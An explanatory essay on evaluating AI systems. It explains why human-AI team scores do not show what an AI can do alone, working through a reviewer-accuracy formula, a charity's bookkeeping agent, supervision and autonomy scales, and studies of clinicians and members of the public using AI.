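# Testing what an AI system can do by itself when the evidence comes from people working with it

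## Why a joint result does not show what the AI can do

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system tasks and grades its outputs to measure how well it does some kind of work. If the system worked alone, the grade describes the system. In much work with AI, however, a person also shapes the result. A lawyer asks a language model (a program that generates text) for a draft contract and then rewrites two clauses. A programmer rejects the first three patches that a coding tool proposes and accepts the fourth. If the contract holds up or the patch works, the person and the AI succeeded together, and nobody can tell from the grade alone which of them supplied the essential part.

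The joint result is enough for many purposes. A client who wants a sound contract and will keep employing the lawyer does not need to know what the AI can do alone. But the joint result is not enough to show, for instance, that the AI could have written the contract without the lawyer.

An *AI system* is a model together with its *harness*, as its operator would deploy it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and retries. A *required property* is something the work cannot succeed without, whoever supplies it. A common example is noticing one's own errors. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should base their tests on a theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing that represents a test-taker as a list of skills, each mastered or not, and each question as a list of the skills it needs. The question "3 + 4 − 1" needs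 addition and subtraction. Suppose two pupils answer it together, one of whom can only add and the other only subtract. Their correct answer is good evidence that the pair had both skills, but no evidence about which pupil had which. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a formal framework for systems assembled from parts, uses the term joint emergence for the same situation, in which two components together produce a capability that neither has alone. Its components may be models, software tools or processes in which a human assists.

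A tester can run the same task under three conditions and score each one separately. In the *unaided* condition, no person acts between the start of the task and its grading, though people will have trained the model, built the harness and written the task beforehand. In the *supervised* condition, a person may intervene only in ways the tester fixed in advance, such as approving or refusing each payment the system proposes. An *intervention* is any human act during a run that changes what the AI system does or delivers. In the *team* condition, the person and the AI system do the task together.

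### Performance and capability

*Performance* is what happened in a test, while *capability* is what the system would do reliably under stated conditions, including in situations that never arise. The distinction comes from one the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between what a speaker knows and what the speaker says on a given day. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

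*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, using "competence" for the underlying knowledge. It is mostly about failures, some of which occur even though the knowledge is there. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Other failures remain after the obstacle is removed. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees only had the wrong vocal tract for speech taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he never acquired its grammar. Firestone advises removing superficial obstacles before treating a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability.

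A team score raises the opposite worry, success without the ability, which Firestone mentions as the more familiar half of the distinction. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who cheats on a test. A student who cheats by having a friend check the answers is much like an AI whose output a person reviews, except that nobody is hiding the review. Millière and Rathkopf also complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes and seldom ask whether a failure was superficial.

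In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, humans beat language models at grammatical agreement across deeply nested clauses. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the humans or better. A tester who removes the person from a joint task can easily repeat the mistake of withholding context from the AI, because the person may have been supplying context that any competent worker would need, as well as the skill being tested. The resulting low score would then understate what the AI can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, concludes more generally that a single test, passed or failed, does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

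*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like fragility. An intact wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and we can measure its fragility by varying the force and recording when it breaks. The paper writes the general form as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ. Measuring a capability means holding the system fixed, varying the conditions that plausibly matter, and seeing how the probability changes. On this view, the presence of a competent human is one component of π, and a team test samples that component at a single value. The test doesn't measure the probability when no human is present, just as tapping a glass in bubble wrap gives little indication of how it would fare without the wrap.

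*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as observable rather than hidden, defining it as what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This disagreement makes little difference here, because even on this stricter definition, a protocol with a person in it measures something different from a protocol without one.

### When a model has a capability

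The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, in short, a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model "tries" to add, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This definition doesn't depend on any view about machine minds.

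The definition responds to three problems with trusting a single test of a model. The model may have been lucky. A program that picks each next word fragment at random will produce any given correct answer if it is run enough times, yet we would credit it with almost no abilities. The conditions may also have been bad, so that a capable model failed. Finally, the model may have succeeded by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer to 23 + 34 without having added anything.

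Harding and Sharadin offer a test for the third possibility. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that is adding will give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this check and asks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one of several sets of conditions.

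A right answer can also come from a human reviewer's correction and have nothing to do with the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about what a model can do from claims about what people can do with it. A model may be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware by using it. They leave open how one kind of claim bears on the other, so their account shows that a joint result needs further analysis but does not provide it.

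They also have to decide what counts as the model. They count only the trained network and treat the surrounding software as part of the test conditions, but concede that this is largely convention. They suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test may as well count as part of the thing tested. An operator deciding about a particular product holds the harness fixed, which is the reason for treating the model and harness together as the AI system. By the same reasoning, one could include the reviewer too, and a team score would then be a good measurement of that three-part system. The score stops being useful when the operator proposes to change the reviewer.

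Harding and Sharadin raise a well-known objection to their own type of account. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid hate speech so successfully that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt any. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Under the definition, the model would then still have an ability it can never exercise, though it seems natural to conclude that the training removed that ability.

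Their reply borrows an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for human abilities in 2017. The amendment requires that some action be practically available to the subject and that trying it would typically bring success, not just that success would follow from trying. For a model that only writes text, the reply measures availability by the probability of the strings that would count as the action, so a model that will never write such strings lacks the ability. The reply seems adequate, but availability comes in degrees and varies with the input and the conditions. The amended account therefore cannot give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can do something unless we specify the circumstances.

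That drawback is acceptable when the question is about deployment. Harding and Sharadin's general protocol discards runs in which the AI system refused or did something other than the task. An operator who wants to know whether the system can do the work alone should count those runs as failures, whatever latent ability the system has. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower notion, the ability a model has in a specific deployment, and a test of unaided work should use that notion.

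### The review formula

In the simplest form of joint work, the AI system produces an answer and a person reviews it, then either leaves it or changes it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right before review. Let *f* be the *false override rate*, the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer makes wrong, and let *d* be the *catch rate*, the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. An error that the reviewer notices but does not fix does not count towards *d*.

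A final answer can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer did not spoil the answer, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of tasks, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer put it right, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*d*. The two cannot both happen on one task, so the shares add:

**team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d***

Two hypothetical teams each do 2,000 tasks. In the first, the AI is right half the time, and a skilled reviewer corrects 80% of its errors without making any right answers wrong. In the second, the AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer makes 5% of its right answers wrong and corrects none of its errors.

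| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers before review | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer puts right | 800 | 0 |
| Right answers after review | 1,800 | 1,805 |
| Team score | 90% | 90.25% |
| AI's score without the reviewer | 50% | 95% |

No realistic test could distinguish these two teams by their scores, even though the first has a weak AI with a good reviewer and the second has a strong AI with a reviewer who makes its work worse. The second team would do better without its reviewer.

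The team score alone does not determine the AI's accuracy. Solving the formula for that accuracy gives *a* = (*T* − *d*)/(1 − *f* − *d*), where *T* is the team score and *f* and *d* do not add up to 1. If *T* is 90%, an AI that is never right fits the result if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and an AI that is always right fits it if the reviewer spoils 10% of the answers. Every accuracy in between also fits some reviewer. *f* and *d* add up to 1 when, for example, a reviewer ignores the AI, does each task afresh and gets 90% right, so that *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. The team score is then 90% for every value of *a* and contains no information about the AI.

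So a tester needs at least the AI's score before review, and preferably the two reviewer rates, which can be estimated by recording each answer before and after review. Experiments that compare joint with solo work find gaps between team and unaided scores, so the difference between the two teams in the table can be a practical problem.

The formula applies only when a reviewer acts once, on a finished answer that is either right or wrong. If the person also chose the approach, gave hints or picked the best of five attempts, the answer was already a joint product before the review, and *a* is no longer the AI's unaided score. The value of *d* may also change with *a*, because a better AI may make fewer gross errors, and the subtle ones that remain may be harder to catch.

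### Decisions that depend on the difference

*Removing the reviewer* is the clearest case. The first team's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the second's rises to 95%. A manager who had seen only the team scores would have had no reason to treat the two proposals differently.

*Changing the reviewer* is a less noticeable version of the same decision, and probably a more common one, since staff leave and workloads grow. If the first team's expert is replaced by someone who catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the team score drops to 70% although the AI has not changed. If the second team's reviewer is replaced by someone who also catches 40% of errors and still spoils 5% of the right answers, the score rises slightly, to 92.25%. A published team score based on a study's experts is therefore a poor guide to the score with the people who will do the reviewing afterwards.

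Forecasting automation from team scores goes wrong in both directions. Suppose the first team's AI improves from 50% to 95% while the reviewer's rates stay the same. The team score rises only from 90% to 99%, so someone who follows only that score will see a gain of nine points instead of 45 and think that little is changing. The opposite error is to see a high team score and expect the human to be redundant soon, when the human has been supplying something that the job requires and the AI lacks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) offers some evidence about what that might be. It estimates the capabilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions and finds similarly shaped profiles, with language and memory for facts among the strongest and action planning among the weakest. In a job that needs all of these, a person who does only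 the planning might look like a minor contributor but be the reason the work succeeds. This is a conjecture about teams, because the estimates come from a battery of test items and not from observed teamwork.

Which evidence to use in judging risk depends on whose ability is the concern. If the concern is that a novice will build malware with the AI's help, the test should measure what the two achieve together, and a poor score for the AI alone is no reassurance. If the concern is that the AI will carry out an attack with nobody directing it, the joint result is the wrong evidence, because the person may have supplied a step on which the attack depended. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together cannot produce the harm, but the model still can, so anyone who gets the model without the filter has an ability that testing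 the two together did not reveal. A human reviewer who stops every dangerous output is the same kind of filter, but may miss some when tired.

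## Stating the claim: the task, the properties it needs and the supervision allowed

Each of these decisions depends on a claim about what an AI system can do, and a tester should write that claim down before testing. For a test to be able to refute it, the claim must specify the system, the range of tasks, the success rate and the amount of human help. "The system can do our bookkeeping" is too loose. If the system files an invoice under the wrong heading, its supporters can reply that the invoice was unusual or that somebody should have been checking.

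Suppose a small charity uses an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions such as editing files) to keep its accounts ledger. Staff email their requests, and the agent makes about 200 edits a month. The charity might claim that this agent, with its present model, prompts and tools, will close the ledger with every entry correct in at least 90% of months if no one intervenes before the month ends. It would take more than one month with errors to refute this claim.

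Medical educators already write claims of this kind about trainees. An entrustable professional activity, or EPA, is a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes one for occupational therapists under eight headings. These include the activity's limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the information that should support the decision, the level of supervision to reach at each stage of training, and an expiry date.

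*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that lapse when an agent's technical specification or environment changes. The charity's claim should also lapse if the developer replaces the model inside the agent, which can happen overnight, or if the charity moves to new accounting software.

### From the task to its required properties

*Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes competencies, which describe a person, from entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which describe the work. One piece of work usually draws on several competencies, so the tester should start from the work and ask what would make it fail.

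Two AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) show how to do this. For *UpBench* (2025), experts turned each freelance job into 5 to 20 checkable criteria and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, splits a request into requirements, each requirement into steps, and each step into the different valid ways of doing it. The last split matters for a ledger because an accountant can correct a wrong entry by amending it or by adding a second entry that cancels it, and a grader who expects only one method will fail a system that used the other.

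Criteria for the finished product can miss a required property, though. If a month contains no errors, the closing ledger doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed one, so the tester has to plant some. The table lists six properties for the charity's agent, with invented pass marks.

| Required property | Observable sign | Pass mark | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding vague requests | The edit matches what the requester meant, where the records can settle it | 99.5% of such requests | The bookkeeper, who rewrites vague emails before the agent sees them |
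| Exact execution | The intended entries change and nothing else does | 99.9% of edits | The agent |
| Noticing errors | The agent flags a wrong entry before the month closes | 90% of errors, with false alarms on at most 1% of right entries | The bookkeeper, in a weekly check against the bank statement |
| Recovering from errors | The entry and everything that depended on it are right again, and the correction is on record | 95% of the errors noticed | Both: the bookkeeper explains the error and the agent corrects it |
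| Staying within permissions | The access log shows no attempt to read, change or pay anything off limits | No breach in any run | The agent, partly because its harness blocks payments |
| Knowing when to ask | The agent asks when the records cannot settle a request, and otherwise gets on with it | Asks in 99% of unsettled cases and at most 5% of the others | The bookkeeper, who telephones the requester |

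The last column shows that the agent alone supplies only two of the six properties, so the charity's good record so far is little evidence about the agent. The limits on false alarms and needless questions are there because an agent could notice every error by flagging every entry, and could catch every case that needed a question by asking about every request.

The pass marks also have to fit the claim about the whole month. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the agent also notices 90% of its slips and repairs 95% of those, only 14.5% of the slips remain, and the chance that all 200 edits end up right rises to about 97%. Suppose the agent also gets ten vague requests a month and two that the records can't settle. If it reads each vague request correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance of reading all ten correctly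 is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. If it asks about each unsettled request 99% of the time, the chance of asking about both is 0.99², or about 98%. Multiplying these three chances gives just over 90%, which is what the charity claimed. A pass mark of 95% for vague requests would be too low, because an agent that only just met it would misread at least one of the ten in about 40% of months.

This multiplication assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches its own misreadings. The first assumption is doubtful, because an agent that misreads one request will probably misread others like it. The arithmetic is good enough for setting pass marks, but it can't replace a test of whole months.

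Knowing when to ask is also hard to reconcile with a claim that allows no human help, because nobody will answer the agent's questions during an unaided month. The agent can still put an unclear item in a suspense account, where accountants hold entries they cannot yet classify, and list its question for later. The tester should decide beforehand to count that as a correct entry, or the test will reward guessing.

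### Construct validity

In each row of the table, we assume that the sign is good evidence of the property. *Construct validity* is the degree to which this is true, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement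 averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

One of the review's eight recommendations is to measure only the property being tested. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a model can also fail it by misreading the question or making an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring program then calculates. The ledger test has a similar problem. An agent that understands a vague request but types the date in the wrong format has failed at execution, and a tester who looks only at the final entry may conclude that it misunderstood the request.

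The wording of a test can also supply the property being tested. If the tester plants a duplicate invoice and tells the agent to look for errors, the agent only has to search. In the charity's office, only the bookkeeper would have given that instruction, and the test was supposed to remove the bookkeeper's contribution. To test whether an agent notices errors, the tester should therefore hide them in ordinary work and not mention them.

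Testers can check validity by comparing scores across several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the idea with mathematics benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*), and the correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). For the ledger, a tester could plant duplicate invoices, swapped digits and payments booked to the wrong project. If agents that catch the duplicates often miss the wrong projects, "noticing errors" is two properties, and the table needs another row.

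### Demand profiling

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, offer a more general way to find out what a task requires. They rate tasks and models on the same scales, so one can compare a task's demands with a model's abilities. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

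Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, five cover areas of knowledge, and two rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, where the question makes no such demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

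Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues gave the written scales to GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the paper's authors also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, scoring 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. That shows people can apply the scales consistently, though outsiders might have agreed less.

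To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level, using only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave this figure about the same. The figure also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

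In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2, and its surplus on the third scale does not make up for that.

Tasks differ in how far strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* models this by subtracting each demand from the matching capability and combining the differences. A setting determines how they are combined, from a plain average to the worst difference alone. Suppose the differences are 3, 3 and −2. With its other constants at zero, the model's formula gives a 79% chance of success from the average and 12% from the worst difference. A required property is by definition one that nothing else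 can replace, so the ledger should use the worst difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each one uses a question's 18 ratings and its guessability to estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The averages below give more weight to the stronger language models. They compared the statistical models with a small language model they trained to predict success from the text of the question.

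| Questions to predict | AUROC from demand ratings | AUROC from question text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The estimated probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those models, so the 88% probably describes how well the method ranks questions by the model's chance of success, not the share of predictions that were correct. The difference matters because OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be just as accurate without distinguishing its successes from its failures.

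The evidence is encouraging for short questions with one checkable answer, but much weaker for long tasks such as a month of bookkeeping. The questions were text only, few involved acting over many steps, and the selection excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones. Few questions were very hard. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, a drop that Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of questions hard enough for the best models. That shortage is presumably worse for the stronger models released since.

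None of the 18 scales measures whether a system stays within its permissions, although Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for such tendencies. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* started with a scale for prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, but dropped the scale because its two AI raters barely agreed on which questions required that ability. An agent needs prospective memory to remember on the 28th what it postponed on the 3rd.

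The 50% definition of ability can also mislead. If each extra level of demand divides the odds of success by four, a model with an ability of 4.3 succeeds 99% of the time only at about level 1. The ledger's pass marks are above 99%, so the charity can use a demand profile to see which properties to worry about, but not to show that the agent meets them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* likewise recommends using its scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

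### Two scales of supervision

The fourth part of the claim, the amount of human help, needs the same precision. "Under human oversight" could describe a bookkeeper who checks every entry or one who glances at a monthly summary.

Medical training uses entrustment scales, which rate how much supervision a trainee needs for a given activity. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* gives a detailed scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. The right-hand column below translates its levels into evidence about the ledger agent.

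| Level | Supervision of the trainee | Evidence the same level would need for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches only | Proof that it cannot change the ledger |
| 2a | Works jointly with a supervisor | A team score |
| 2b | Works alone with a supervisor standing by | Results, with a log of every time the supervisor stepped in |
| 3a | Supervisor checks every item | Accuracy before checking, and the checker's catch rate and false override rate |
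| 3b | Supervisor checks key items | The same, plus the error rate on entries that nobody checks |
| 3c | Supervisor checks key items if needed | The same, plus the share of wrong entries that trigger a check |
| 4 | Works independently | An unaided score on whole months |
| 5 | Can teach | The agent's own catch rate and false override rate when it reviews others' work |

The claim should describe the supervision in words, because the same number can mean different things on different scales. Level 5 on the Taiwanese scale means that the trainee can teach, but on the scale used in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* it means that the trainee can work without supervision.

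*A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* distinguishes entrustment scales that record what the supervisor did from those that record what the trainee may do next time. An AI test records past interventions, and the tester has to infer from them how much supervision the system will need. The inference fails if interventions are missing because the supervisor was not watching. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors had to state whether they had directly observed the student before rating them. Someone who supervises an agent should have to answer the same question.

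A low level doesn't necessarily mean low ability. *Bridging the gap* describes emergency departments that must supervise first-year doctors at all times, so those doctors may be unable to reach the unsupervised level however good they are. If the charity's rules require a person to approve every payment, its agent will also stay at a supervised level for payments.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their levels to sort agents by risk. Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person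 calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request, so a test can only measure how well they perform together. When the user is a collaborator, the user and the agent can each take over parts of the job, and the tester needs a log of who did what. When the user is a consultant, the tester should record the exact advice, because a bookkeeper who replies "that looks like a duplicate" has noticed the problem for the agent. An approver only unblocks the agent, for instance by supplying a password, and signs off on consequential actions. The evidence at that level must show that the agent does everything else unaided and stops whenever it should, and that the approver rejects bad proposals. An observer can only switch the agent off, so the claim needs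 a score for the agent working without help and an off switch that works.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a required success rate and runs the agent with no help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who may approve or refuse actions, then with one who may also advise, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. The procedure is only a sketch, and it fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, since a more capable agent will reach the required rate with less help. But the charity needs to know the least help an agent requires before it reduces the bookkeeper's hours. The tester would have to count refusals as well as advice, because an approver who keeps refusing until the right entry appears has in effect chosen it.

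## Comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the two together

To find out whether the charity could do without its bookkeeper or its agent, a tester can run a *three-way comparison*, giving the same tasks to the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines two differences between the resulting scores. The *gain over the human* is the team's average score minus the human's. The *gain over the AI* is the team's average score minus the AI's unaided score. If the human scores 60%, the AI 70% and the team 85%, the gains are 25 and 15 percentage points.

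The gain over the AI matters more for judging the AI, because it is the error someone makes by mistaking the team score for the AI's own. When a person reviews finished answers, the review formula gives a gain of (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, which is the share of answers the reviewer corrects minus the share the reviewer changes from right to wrong. Subtracting the gain over the AI from the gain over the human cancels the team score and leaves the AI's lead over the human when each works alone, which is 10 points in the example.

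| Team compared with the human | Team compared with the AI | What follows about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | It helps this person, but the team score overstates what it does alone |
| Better | Worse | It is more accurate than the human or the team, and the person's involvement costs accuracy |
| Worse | Better | It is less accurate than the human or the team, and its involvement costs accuracy |
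| Worse | Worse | It does better alone than the team score suggests, and so does the human |

How much the team outscores the AI alone matters, as well as whether it does, because an AI that scores one point below the team is much closer to doing the work without a person than one that scores 60 points below.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses *augmentation* for cases where the team beats the human alone and *synergy* for cases where it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Many studies report only augmentation. That can be enough where law or safety rules out full automation, but it doesn't show what the AI can do alone.

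Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that reported all three scores and found 106 in 74 papers published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the results only describe how people worked with the AI of those years. The researchers took 370 effect sizes from the experiments, measured as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. To measure synergy, they compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone.

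| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

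On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. Results varied a lot, and the best predictor of a team's result was whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but anyone who saw only the team scores would have concluded that it was much better with birds.

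Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to overrule it. The data also fit a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a better AI could raise the team's score only to the extent that the person accepted its output. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

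In the most recent reply to the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers. They found that the typical study had one session, no practice trials and a median of 30 tasks. Only ten had a condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. With that feedback, the average team did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = +0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about the ten may explain the difference. Still, people plausibly learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong,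 so a team's score from the first half-hour with a system may poorly predict how the same team would do a year later.

### Clinicians with an AI model

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. The data cover six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician's judgement of one case. Clinicians and models both gave a probability of disease, and the score for each read was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is that probability and *y* is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who puts the chance at 80% scores 0.96 if the disease is present and 0.36 if it is absent.

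In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted clinicians but lower than the model alone. The last column below shows the assisted clinicians' gain over unassisted clinicians divided by the model's lead over unassisted clinicians.

| Setting | Reads | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI | Share of the AI's lead that clinicians made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
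| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

The percentages are rough because the gains are small and uncertain. The gain over the clinician is clearly above zero in four settings, but not in the two X-ray settings with patient history. The losses against the model range from 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors, so chance could explain a single row but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, so one reading may have influenced the next.

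Judging the model by how much the clinicians improved would have underestimated its lead by more than half in the X-ray settings. The performance measure probably favors the models somewhat, because it rewards accurate probabilities and doctors are more used to making decisions than stating percentages. However, the results are similar in research on face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that people with an AI's advice did not outperform the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it reviews.

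### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between a human-AI team and the AI alone, found in an Oxford trial with 1,298 members of the British public. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are about two years old and well behind current models.

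Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group supplied 600 answers.

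Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used a search engine, chose the right action about as often as people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

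In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 points were lost before the person had any good suggestion to use. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out necessary information, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. People then lost at least another 34 points by leaving the right suggestion out of their answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose hardly better than a random draw from the suggestions.

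The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because an answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours whoever lists more conditions. More importantly, the models had an easier task when working alone. They received a complete description written by doctors, while in the conversations they had to get the facts from a layperson, so the team score understates what the models knew. But advising the public also requires asking the right questions. The unaided score of 94.9% doesn't measure that, and it therefore overstates how ready the models were for the job.

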